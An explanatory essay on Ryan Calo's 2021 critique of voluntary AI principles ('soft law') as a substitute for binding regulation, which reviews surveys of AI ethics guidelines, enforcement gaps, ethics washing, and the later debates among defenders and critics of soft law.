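# Ryan Calo's "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law"

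## Soft law and the wave of AI principles before 2021

"Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law" is a four-page essay by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington and co-founder of its Tech Policy Lab. It appeared in 2021 in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, a journal of the engineers' association IEEE. Calo criticizes the spread of voluntary principles for artificial intelligence (AI) as a substitute for binding law. By 2021, companies, governments and other bodies had published well over a hundred sets of these principles, and several scholars had complained that hardly anyone could enforce them.

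Soft law means instruments that set expectations for conduct but a government cannot directly enforce, such as principles, codes and private standards. Hard law means binding rules that public authorities or courts can enforce: statutes, regulations and the liability that judges develop case by case. AI principles, which are published statements of values like fairness or transparency, are soft law.

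### A principle and a statute side by side

Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants, and its website says its AI will follow the principle of not discriminating. The software learns from records of past employees, so someone has to decide what counts as a good employee. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers what happens if the company picks "rarely late". Poorer people may live farther from the city center and get stuck in traffic more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the software will rank them lower, including those who do the job best, even if nobody at the company intends this. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program from old admission files, and the program disfavored women and people with an immigrant background,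 as the earlier human selectors apparently had.

The company can rewrite or delete its own principle, but no employer can amend the corresponding U.S. federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A rejected applicant who relies on the principle can write to the company or a newspaper and hope for an answer. Under Title VII, the applicant can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, and can later sue in federal court even if the agency declines to take up the case.

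What the applicant would have to prove under the principle is anyone's guess, since a one-line promise of non-discrimination rarely defines a breach and names nobody to judge one. Title VII offers two routes. The applicant can show that the employer discriminated on purpose. Or the applicant can show that a hiring practice screens out a protected group disproportionately, in which case the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even then the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. An employer that loses may have to change the practice, hire the applicant and pay lost wages, and intentional discrimination can bring damages on top. A company that breaches only its principle risks embarrassment. (A regulator might treat a principle that the company ignores as a deceptive claim to consumers,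 but then a consumer-protection statute is doing the work.)

The statute also has gaps. Most anti-discrimination laws, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, cover only protected characteristics such as skin colour. If the punctuality rule hurt people who live far away, and no protected group was overrepresented among them, the statute would not protect them, while a broad principle of fairness would still apply to them on paper. AI systems are also often opaque, so a rejected applicant may never learn that they had grounds for complaint.

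Technology tends to change faster than legislatures and regulators can respond, which scholars of regulation call the "pacing problem". Legislatures take years to pass a statute, while a company or a professional society can write a page of principles in weeks.

### How the principles multiplied

A great many sets of AI principles appeared from about 2016. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of them at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set every other day. "They were coming in waves," she said in *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). As she collected them, she could see that some vocabulary recurred but could not tell how similar the documents were, and she wanted a way to compare them. Her team's study, published in January 2020, compared 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight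 themes.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched more broadly, for any document containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, and found 84, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Universities, intergovernmental organizations, nonprofits and professional societies had issued most of the rest. American and British organizations issued 34 of the 84, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. The documents range from the short corporate principles of Google and Microsoft to a report by a committee of the British House of Lords.

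AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, kept an inventory to which anyone could submit a document. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reports that it held more than 160 documents by April 2020. (The description in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) gives 173, while the front page gives 167.) These totals overlap, so they can't be added together, and Arizona State University later produced a larger database of soft-law programs. But they all suggest that the field became crowded within about four years.

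Unlike the other two studies, AlgorithmWatch's inventory sorted documents by whether the issuer could make anyone comply. It left out adopted legislation because laws bind by definition. A "binding agreement" needed some means of sanctioning a breach, such as a certificate the issuer could revoke or an ethics board with at least the power to question a company's decision. A "voluntary commitment" was a promise to comply that left the consequences of non-compliance unspecified. "Recommendations" addressed the conduct of others. Soft law can therefore have an enforcement mechanism, meaning anything that attaches consequences to breaking a rule or promise, even when no state enforces it. But Haas and Gießler found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the more than 160 documents. They noted that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement even the IEEE's guidelines, although many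 of their engineers were IEEE members.

### Agreement in words

The documents look alike on a quick reading. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them, and sustainability (14) and solidarity (6) were rare.

Some of that convergence comes from the breadth of the categories. "Transparency" in the study included terms such as explainability, communication and disclosure, so a promise to explain decisions in plain language and a demand to publish source code could both count toward the same 73. The study's closer reading found that issuers disagreed about what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom and what it applied to, and how to carry it out. On transparency, mainly data protection offices and nonprofits proposed audits, while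 the private sector proposed most of the technical fixes. Justice could mean removing bias from a dataset or having a right to challenge a decision and obtain redress. Companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias.

Responsibility was even vaguer. Issuers rarely defined it, and those that named a responsible party differed on whether it was developers, designers, institutions or industry. They also disagreed on whether an AI system could be accountable as a person is. Principles could also conflict. Collecting larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data, and the documents did not make clear which value should take priority or who should decide. In the hiring example, "our AI will not discriminate" might commit the company to testing its training data, to hearing appeals, or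 to no specific action.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared a smaller set of 21 major guidelines and gave a less flattering explanation for their convergence. (The 2020 journal version covers 22 guidelines, according to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).) Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21, and he observed that these were largely topics for which engineers already had technical fixes or could expect to develop them. Topics without such fixes received less attention. Hardly any of the guidelines discussed political abuse of AI through propaganda or election fraud, and virtually none dealt with the low-paid workers who label training data. Only the Montréal Declaration, a code from the Université de Montréal, addressed democratic control of AI. The guidelines ranged in length from 75 words at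 Microsoft to more than 108,000 in one of the IEEE's documents, and only two contained any real technical explanation.

### Criticism before Calo's essay

The complaint that this activity served to keep legislators away predates most of the counts of AI principles. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that much of the debate about technology ethics gave companies and governments "an easy alternative to government regulation". He described a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker said the British government was responsible. Wagner used the example to show that a company could present itself as ethical while disclaiming responsibility for breaking the law.

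Wagner's other main example is the European Commission, which in 2018 promised AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation. He thought that recasting rights as ethical guidance reduced them to "potential fundamental rights", which give an injured person no legal recourse. The Commission threatened stricter rules but did not specify what would trigger them. Wagner thought companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before legislation followed.

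Wagner used the term "ethics-washing" and credited it to a talk that the law professor Chris Marsden gave in May 2018. Ethics washing means using ethical statements to look responsible or to fend off regulation without changing conduct. To separate it from serious work, Wagner proposed six minimum criteria:

- early and regular participation by the people and groups concerned
- some mechanism for independent outside oversight
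- openness about why the organization took its decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing those and not others
- no use of ethics as a replacement for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict

This test is harder to meet than it looks, and Wagner thought that neither DeepMind nor the Commission had met much of it. But none of its six criteria requires a penalty, so a company could meet them all and still break its commitments without being penalized.

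Hagendorff focused on penalties, arguing that ethics lacks the means to enforce its own claims. A company that departs from a code may lose some reputation, or its engineers may lose membership of a professional body, but he considered both threats weak. He argued that this weakness is part of the appeal, because industry guidelines suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and specific laws are unnecessary, a point for which he cited a 2017 paper by Calo. He added that companies could mention the Partnership on AI, an association whose members included Amazon, Facebook and Google, whenever they wanted to quiet calls for legal regulation.

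Hagendorff's evidence that codes do not change behavior came from a 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven scenarios involving ethical decisions at work, and showed only some of them the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario. Hagendorff concluded that the effect of such codes is "almost zero", which slightly overstates the result. A sample of 168 people can miss a small effect, and the experiment did not test a code that an employer builds into product reviews and promotions. Still, the result counts heavily against the idea that publishing good principles is enough by itself.

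He acknowledged exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US military project, after its employees protested. He suspected that Google also feared for its reputation. He wanted legal frameworks, independent audits and institutions that would hear complaints and compensate people for harm, but he spent more of the paper on the character and training of the people who build AI.

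Whether a set of principles is ethics washing depends on its purpose, which counting documents cannot establish. AlgorithmWatch held that a public vow to follow guidelines has some value, since employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold the organization to it, but that outsiders may fairly presume window-dressing if the organization has set up no governance mechanism. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing was on the rise but thought the backlash had begun to trivialize ethics and moral philosophy as such.

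Legal force does not guarantee good content either. In *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021) gave the example of President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, which bound federal agencies and listed civil liberties and privacy among its principles. The policy that followed directed agencies to reduce regulatory barriers to AI. Daly and colleagues called this "law washing", where a rule's binding force does not in itself prevent unethical uses.

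Governments were meanwhile at least discussing how to move beyond principles. In the foreword to *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), Lord Clement-Jones described 2019 as the year in which countries signed up to international AI principles, including those of the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2020, he wrote, attention turned to how to apply them. There was no agreement on what a law should look like. Zuiderveen Borgesius had thought additional regulation was probably necessary but opposed a single set of rules for all AI, because the values at stake differ so much between sectors. In December 2020 a committee of the Council of Europe, the human rights organization that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a study concluding that existing rules were inadequate and that a new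 legal framework covering AI across sectors was needed.

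## Calo's argument, from his earlier work to the 2021 essay

Before he criticized AI principles, Calo had spent years working on what government itself should do about robots and AI. In September 2014 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published his "The case for a federal robotics commission". The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, cites it next to Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms", which also proposes a specialized agency. Calo's CV lists a seat on R Street's board. It also dates his law review article "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" to 2015.

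Two years later, Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* mapped the questions that AI raised for lawmakers. It began with justice and equity, which covered unequal performance across groups and the use of AI to make consequential decisions about people. One section explained why he called the subject "policy". The paper is evidently the 2017 one that Hagendorff cited against industry guidelines. But Calo had worked on a set of principles himself, as a member of the law committee for *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE's 2016 document on AI ethics.

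### Repairing the law piece by piece

Calo explained his method in an April interview with Hendrix (2021), *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He said that a scholar of law and technology asks what a new technology makes possible, and then which assumptions behind existing law no longer hold.

His example was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main U.S. statute against hacking. Journalists, academics and nonprofits are often the ones who discover that a system is unsafe or treats racial groups differently, and they have to probe the system to find out. The company can respond with a cease-and-desist letter or a lawsuit under the Act. Calo wanted U.S. law to protect this kind of investigation explicitly, and said he could name seven more such changes. A reform like this could be short and would not require Congress to settle what counts as AI.

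This approach does not lead naturally to one statute for all AI. "There is no possible way to have some omnibus AI law," Calo says in *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?*, a page from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. He preferred to ask how human experience was changing and which legal assumptions no longer held. Hiring software and a delivery robot may both use machine learning, but the software mostly raises questions about discrimination, while the robot mostly raises questions about who pays when it injures someone.

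Calo also looked to powers that government already had. Stanford CIS quotes him on a workshop he helped organize, probably the Obama White House's first on AI policy, which he hosted. He said the idea was for government to use other means, such as coordination among agencies and procurement, rather than "to step in and regulate AI."

Procurement works through contracts. A city that buys software to screen benefit claims can require the vendor to test it for bias and hand over the results, and can sue if the vendor fails. The vendor has a legal duty even if no legislature has passed an AI law. But procurement only reaches companies that sell to the government, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software.

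Calo also worried about federal legislation, at least on privacy. In Stanford CIS's *Policing AI*, he says that if states such as California pass many laws that industry finds burdensome, support grows for a federal law meant partly to override what the innovative states have done. A binding national law can therefore leave people with less protection than they had before.

### Two events in April 2021

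Calo spoke to Hendrix shortly after the European Commission proposed comprehensive AI regulation. He described it as what Americans would call an omnibus approach, and he liked much of it. It dealt with the quality of training data, risks that are hard to foresee, and the need for a human who understands a system and can intervene. He recognized many themes from his own roadmap.

He also thought the Commission's proposal would not fit easily into American law, which takes harm to "bones" much more seriously than harm to "bits". A company can rarely escape liability for physical injury but can often escape it for digital harm. The proposal's list of outright bans included digital harms such as the manipulation of vulnerable people and indiscriminate surveillance. It left military uses alone, and Calo thought it was aimed mainly at companies like Google and Facebook and left governments room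 to keep using AI.

Calo was "very skeptical" of the general complaint that such rules hurt innovation. Companies benefit from knowing what is allowed before they invest in it. He gave more weight to the argument that compliance costs would protect Google, Microsoft and Facebook from smaller competitors, though he noted that legislators can exempt companies below a certain size.

Calo said that the United States lacked some of the legal pieces it needed, but he could not imagine it wanting a similar comprehensive law. "It's just not in our DNA here in a way," he said.

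Calo was much more excited about a blog post published that week, in which a staff attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, warned companies about their use of AI. He considered this "a huge deal", because staff attorneys do not publish such things without approval. The attorney wrote that the agency's existing power over unfair and deceptive practices would cover the sale of racially biased algorithms, and warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI could do. Calo had long been annoyed that the FTC pursued unsupported claims about dietary supplements while companies said outlandish things about AI. He expected more enforcement to follow, and asked where this language had been in the late 1990s, when the government left online privacy to self-regulation.

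Calo also described limits on the FTC's power. The general ban on unfair and deceptive practices is broad, but the agency can obtain penalties under it only by going to court or when a company violates an earlier settlement. Its statutes on credit reporting and equal credit opportunity are narrower but carry penalties more directly. The agency could once call a practice unfair because it was immoral or against public policy. It then adopted a cost-benefit test, which Congress wrote into the statute in the 1990s. Calo wanted Congress to repeal that test and give the agency more money and staff.

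### The special issue

Calo's essay appeared in a special issue more favorable to soft law than one might expect. It is the first paper in IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), half of a double issue with a sister magazine. The guest editors, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), explain that the articles came out of an Arizona State University project with funding from the Charles Koch Foundation, which is known for supporting free-market causes. The project held a workshop in Washington in January 2020 and another online that October. It aimed to make soft law more trustworthy and effective, so the organizers had already assumed that soft law was worth improving.

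In a paper for the project's conference, Pozza (2020) wrote that common principles and standards could become a kind of soft law that "may operate in place of regulatory approaches". He thought this was already happening in some areas, where companies were moving from broad principles to specific standards and tools.

The editors took a more moderate position. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael, introducing the *Transactions* half, called soft law "an interim solution" for technologies that spread faster than legislatures can act. They did not mean it to reduce the need for regulation, but they also warned against "reactive and premature laws". It is hard to decide when the interim is over, and a company that prefers voluntary rules can always say it is too early for a statute.

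The magazine half includes examples of soft and hard law working together. Emile Loza de Siles described a voluntary cybersecurity framework from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology that became the basis for binding requirements in several federal agencies. Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley, of the Charles Koch Institute, wanted hard law for the government's use of facial recognition but soft law for commercial uses. The editors concluded that soft law alone could not solve every problem and urged organizations not to waste resources on programs that nobody intended to enforce, both points Calo could have agreed with.

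It is reasonable to be wary of the funding, since a foundation that favors lighter regulation was paying for research into an alternative to regulation. It gave a second phase of the project $430,000 for 2023–24, according to Arizona State University's *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2*. But the editors disclosed the money and put a critic's essay at the front. If the funding had an effect, it more likely influenced the choice of question for the workshops than who was allowed to contribute.

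### The essay

The essay went online on September 16, 2021. The argument below comes from several passages of it quoted in *Against AI Half Measures*, a 2025 law article by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues.

Calo begins by observing that law and legal institutions have changed little in response to AI, even though it is supposedly the transformative technology of our time. "What we have instead are principles," he writes. "We are awash in them." His examples include Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM, which had each released principles. They had also helped form the Partnership on AI, which has its own "tenets." The White House, the Department of Defense, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the OECD had principles too. Even organizations that had campaigned for concrete legal reform had published or endorsed some.

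Calo finds the impulse to publish principles understandable, because an organization can do so without the consensus and rigid process that law requires. He also concedes that common principles "can lay a foundation for societal change", but insists they are "no substitute for law and official policy".

His reason is that the market gives companies no incentive to forgo profit for other people's sake. "No invisible hand guides market participants to charity," he writes, using a phrase from Adam Smith, who thought that people pursuing their own gain could end up benefiting the public. Calo adds that the internet is not Eden, that Uber and Airbnb "are not sharing with anyone", and that AI is no "magical genie-in-training". He had already written about Uber in "The Taking Economy", a 2017 article with Alex Rosenblat on the company's use of information and power. He thinks the law's role is to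 understand technological change, channel it and address it "with rules, not aspirations".

None of these passages explains the carousel in the title. It presumably refers to principles being proposed again and again while the law stays the same. It could also refer to each new technology getting its own round of self-regulation, which would fit Calo's remark to Hendrix about privacy in the 1990s.

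Hartzog and colleagues go further than the passages they quote, arguing that principles can delay binding rules because a company that points to its principles and ethics committee gives the illusion of progress. They also call self-imposed codes simply ineffective, while Calo allowed that principles could be a foundation for something else. Hartzog (2023) had already brought Calo's complaint about the flood of principles to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*.

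### Does the conclusion follow?

Calo was clearly right that principles were abundant. Whether he was also right that the law had changed little depends on whether applying existing law to AI counts as change. Title VII covers hiring software without mentioning AI, and Calo had just praised the FTC for announcing that its old powers applied to algorithms. His claim is stronger if limited to new law, and in that form it was largely correct for the United States in 2021.

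The word "instead" is harder to defend if it means that principles took the place of statutes. The difficulty of legislating could explain both the many sets of principles and the lack of legislation. Calo's own explanation in April was that Americans had no appetite for a comprehensive law. If so, there would have been no such law even without the principles. The European Commission promised ethics guidelines and later proposed a binding regulation, so principles do not always prevent legislation. A bill that legislators dropped because companies had adopted a code would be good evidence that principles delayed legislation, but the quoted passages contain no such example.

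The argument from incentives is better, although it rests on analogies with the internet and Uber rather than data about AI companies. Hartzog and colleagues cite press reports on the conduct of companies that had publicly committed to AI ethics, including IBM's work on a surveillance program in the Philippines and Google's plans for a censored search engine. These cases show that a company can make such a commitment and still act in ways critics consider unethical, but not how often this happens.

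One could also object that companies behave well for reasons other than charity. In the magazine half of the special issue, Lucille Tournas and Diana Bowman propose that insurers require their customers to follow AI standards. A company might then comply to keep its coverage, so the state may not be the only body that can discipline it. But this works because the insurer penalizes non-compliance, and hardly any of the documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory carried a penalty. Calo's criticism therefore holds for most of the principles that existed when he wrote, but is weaker against soft law in general.

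"Rules, not aspirations" also leaves open which rules. Some of Calo's earlier proposals are candidates, such as legal protection for outside researchers and a stronger FTC. They are compatible with his rejection of an omnibus law, since binding rules can be spread across many statutes. His remark that the government should not "step in and regulate AI" is harder to reconcile with a call for binding rules. He may only have been describing the purpose of the workshop, and the procurement he recommended does create enforceable duties. But coordination among agencies creates none by itself, so on this point he asks for more in the essay than he did at the workshop.

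Calo's enthusiasm for the FTC's blog post suggests that he distinguished between statements backed by enforcement power and those that weren't. The post itself was no more binding than a corporate principle, but the FTC could investigate companies and take them to court under a statute already in force.

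## Defenders and critics of soft law after the essay

Gary Marchant, an Arizona State law professor and one of the special issue's editors, had conceded much of Calo's criticism before Calo published it. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the "good guys" comply with soft law and the "bad guys" do not. He added that soft law's vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and that it sometimes only makes a problem look solved. He still defended soft law as a second-best solution that was often the only one available.

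### The case for soft law

Marchant expected legislatures to pass piecemeal AI regulation at best over the next few years. AI cuts across industries and agencies and changes faster than rules do, and governments hesitate to burden a technology in which they compete with other countries. He also thought that many of AI's risks fell outside any agency's jurisdiction. He listed biased algorithms among them, although Title VII already covered biased hiring software. With soft law, an organization can revise its rules quickly, several organizations can try different approaches at once, and a standard can apply across borders.

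John Villasenor made a similar case in 2020, in Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*. (Brookings disclosed support from Microsoft, Google and IBM, and said that donations do not influence its findings.) He thought it would make no sense to staff agencies to cover every use of AI, so he wanted to divide the work between regulation and soft law. He thought driverless cars needed regulation because their failures can seriously harm people and they take about as long to develop as rules do. For AI that deals with online disinformation, the law could require transparency in general terms and leave the details to experts. He admitted that soft law is not always faster, since standards can take years to write.

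Villasenor's success stories include Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which are poor analogies for AI ethics. A manufacturer that ignores the Wi-Fi standard makes laptops that can't connect, but a company can still sell its software if it ignores a fairness principle. Marchant recognized this difference in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), which appeared thirteen days after Calo's essay went online. He wrote that guidelines work better when every company has a reason to follow them. He thought it harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits, such as one against manipulating people. Calo makes much the same point in his remark about the invisible hand.

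Adam Thierer, another contributor to the special issue, was less inclined to treat soft law as second best. In Technology Liberation Front's *AI Governance on the Ground vs on the Books* (2022), he pointed to privacy professionals, who refine their own standards and try to hold organizations to their promises. He thought such work could complement formal rules and sometimes replace them. A commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, reports that an undated slideshow was "essentially all" that guided federal policy on driverless cars. The commentary credits officials with recognizing how poorly their institutions could govern new technology, though a critic of soft law could cite the same slideshow as evidence that government had given up.

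Calo had already granted that principles are easier to produce than law. Speed, flexibility and reach explain why an organization would publish principles, but he was asking why a company would follow them at a cost. Marchant addresses that question with a list of indirect enforcers: insurers can refuse liability coverage, funders can withhold grants, and business partners can insist on certification. His best example is stem cell research, where the top journals require authors to show that they followed agreed standards. Gutierrez added buyers to the list in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022).

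Soft law is easier to enforce when the enforcer can withhold something the other party needs. A journal has leverage over biologists because they need to publish, but a company selling hiring software doesn't. An insurer cares about discrimination mainly when its customer could lose a lawsuit over it, so its pressure is strongest where hard law already creates liability.

Marchant's other two enforcers are the FTC, which can pursue a company that breaks a public commitment, and the courts, which can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care. Both rely on hard law to impose a penalty, which supports Calo's view that principles need law behind them. Both also give a cautious company a reason to promise less.

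Marchant warned people who would rather wait for statutes that they could wait a very long time. Fifteen years earlier, he had heard people insist that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had no statute specific to it. The warning is fair, but the example doesn't show whether soft law filled a gap that would have existed anyway or helped prevent legislation.

### What the Arizona State database measured

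Gutierrez and Marchant's team also collected data, searching for soft law programs on the governance of AI methods or applications that had appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634, the earliest from 2001. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, which the two wrote to launch the database, dates about 90 percent of the programs to 2017–2019 and attributes 36 percent to the public sector alone. As Marchant often pointed out, soft law was therefore never just industry self-regulation. *Soft law 2.0*, the project's post on the OECD's AI policy site, attributes under 2 percent of programs in Europe to private companies acting alone.

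The team described each program with 14 variables, such as its origin, its type and who led it. They then labeled passages of its text using 15 themes and 78 sub-themes. One variable recorded whether a program publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, and about 30 percent of programs did. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that organizations would "certainly" abandon a program they had no interest in enforcing.

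The 30 percent is a generous count because it includes training employees, setting a budget and naming an internal "champion" for the issue, as well as outside verification. The team sorted mechanisms by whether they relied on an organization's own resources or on outsiders, and by whether they were actions or people. Training, budgets and champions don't necessarily penalize a company that breaks its word. AlgorithmWatch had found a much lower rate when it looked for practical enforcement. Even a committee may have little power. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) notes that corporate ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects. According to a summary by Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), Sara Jordan argued in the magazine half of the special issue that a review board must be able to compel action.

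However, the 70 percent includes many documents that nobody could violate. More than half of the programs in the database, 344, are recommendations and strategies. Another 158 are sets of principles, while only 60 are standards and 16 are certification or voluntary programs. The most frequently labeled theme was education and the displacement of labor. If a government strategy recommends teaching more people about AI, the lack of a penalty matters little. A more useful figure would be the share of programs without an enforcement mechanism among those that tell companies how to behave.

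Neither percentage measures compliance. A company may enforce its principles through internal reviews that it never publicizes, or announce an ethics committee and ignore its advice. To measure compliance, researchers would have to compare what organizations promised with what they did, for example by checking whether a company that promised bias tests ran them before release. The database records what programs contained at the end of 2019. It supports Calo's complaint that principles usually came without consequences, but it can't show how often anyone broke them.

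### Soft Law 2.0

Gutierrez and Marchant took the finding seriously. Gutierrez wrote in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (2021), part of the special issue, that soft law's most cited weakness was its dependence on the right incentives. The OECD post went further and said that industry's use of soft law was "in a state of crisis" after scandals at major corporations, and that programs without enforcement could look like tools for ethics washing. It proposed a remedy called "Soft Law 2.0", a name Marchant and Gutierrez also used in the title of a 2023 law journal article.

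The idea of Soft Law 2.0 is to settle, before a program starts, why anyone would comply and how anyone would check. Suppose an association of employers writes a standard for hiring software. Under the old approach, it would publish the standard and invite members to endorse it. Under Soft Law 2.0, it might first arrange for insurers to make the standard a condition of coverage, then have outside auditors certify each member's software. An employer that failed the audit would lose its certificate and perhaps its insurance.

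A program like this would escape most of Calo's criticism because it doesn't rely on goodwill. But nobody has to set one up, and an industry that wants weak rules can keep publishing the old kind. The incentive problem therefore returns when someone decides what sort of program to create.

The post's own example shows that the threat of hard law can overcome this. Video game publishers created a rating system to keep the government from interfering in their business, and Marchant thought the same threat could make private standards for driverless cars effective. But Wagner and Hagendorff had worried that voluntary codes persuade legislators to leave an industry alone, and Leslie and colleagues observed in 2021 that many organizations with AI principles had argued strongly for self-regulation. If that argument succeeds, the threat fades and organizations have less reason to comply. Soft Law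 2.0 therefore works best when legislators remain visibly willing to act.

The number of programs was a separate problem. Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed a "governance coordinating committee" that would track programs, point out gaps and contradictions, and score how well each met its goals. Marchant admitted they had not settled who would fund it or how it would earn trust. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) still describes soft law efforts competing for market share and a demand for ways to make them compatible.

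### Is AI ethics useless?

The critics of 2022 wrote mostly about AI ethics, which overlaps with soft law but has a different purpose. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a review of 200 guidelines and recommendations. They report that 98 percent served only as soft law, while 4.5 percent proposed stricter regulation. Among government documents, 18.7 percent proposed binding rules.

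The first two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some documents must fall in both groups, and "only" cannot be right for all of the 98 percent. A collection of guidelines will also consist mostly of soft law. The figure for governments is more informative, because governments can propose binding rules and mostly did not do so in these documents. But a government that publishes a guideline may be drafting a statute separately.

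Corrêa and colleagues cite Calo's 2017 *Artificial Intelligence Policy* but not the 2021 essay. They say Calo thinks guidelines serve only as a marketing strategy, but in the passage they quote, he makes the milder claim that efforts on AI ethics "probably cannot replace policy-making".

The paper's own argument rests on a comparison with medicine. Doctors share the goal of patient health and can lose their licenses for misconduct. Software developers usually need no license, and their professional societies can't stop them from working. The paper describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, where researchers had expected unusual attention to ethics. Developers there accepted transparency as an aim but did not formally pursue it, and one described the team's responsibility as keeping the project on schedule.

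Corrêa and colleagues therefore want to regulate developers as a profession. A license would give an engineer a reason to refuse an unethical order, though it would do little to restrain the executive who gave it. Their Brazilian example also shows that legislation can be as vague as a company's code. In September 2021 Brazil's lower house approved an AI bill made up of foundations and principles, and Corrêa and colleagues complained that a bill with "prohibitions and sanctions" was still a long way off.

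Luke Munn's "The uselessness of AI ethics", also from 2022, is the best-known attack of this kind. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) summarizes his view that principles are "meaningless, isolated, and toothless". They use contested terms without explaining them, they have little connection with engineering work, and nobody enforces them. According to *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024), Munn also holds that companies use ethics to delay or avoid regulation. Calo makes a similar complaint, but this doesn't show that Munn took it from him, since Wagner and Hagendorff had said similar things earlier.

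The paper on assurance arguments responds by trying to make principles usable. An assurance argument, a method from safety engineering, breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. For the hiring software, "this system is fair" might lead to claims about error rates in particular groups, each backed by test results. Munn preferred detailed work such as checking where training data came from, and the paper notes that its framework allows for this. The method is a fairly good answer to the charges that principles are "meaningless" and "isolated", but it addresses "toothless" only if a regulator or customer insists on seeing the argument. The paper acknowledges that principles alone won't guarantee ethical AI.

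*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that Munn's criticism is partly unfair. It distinguishes ethics built into a system from the wider effort to bring AI and ethics closer together, and places most principles in the second group. On this view, it is wrong to fault a principle because an engineer can't apply it directly. This is a reasonable defense of principles as ethics, but Calo objected to using them in place of law, and principles that were never meant to control conduct are even less suited to that use.

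*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) gave a different reply before either Calo's essay or Munn's paper appeared. It acknowledged the charge that principles were toothless, but answered that they were already playing a fundamental role in how regulation was developing in the EU and the United States. If so, a principle could matter a great deal even if no one ever enforced it, because legislators might borrow it.

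### Statutes, courts and institutions

Marco Pasqua developed this reply in a series for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, he describes soft law as a "living laboratory" where governments can test ideas such as risk assessments and audits before making them compulsory. His main example is the EU's AI Act, whose transparency and accountability requirements he traces to the 2019 ethics guidelines. Wagner had criticized those guidelines in advance as a retreat from law.

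The example is weak evidence that soft law works as a laboratory for legislation. Similar wording shows that ideas passed from the guidelines to the law, but not that the guidelines led to the law passing sooner or improved it. An experiment also needs someone to record the results. If most programs disclose no way to check compliance, legislators learn which principles people will endorse but very little about which ones work.

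Pasqua writes that only hard law can prohibit abusive uses of AI and give victims a remedy, and that an ethical charter can't determine who is criminally liable for what an AI system does.

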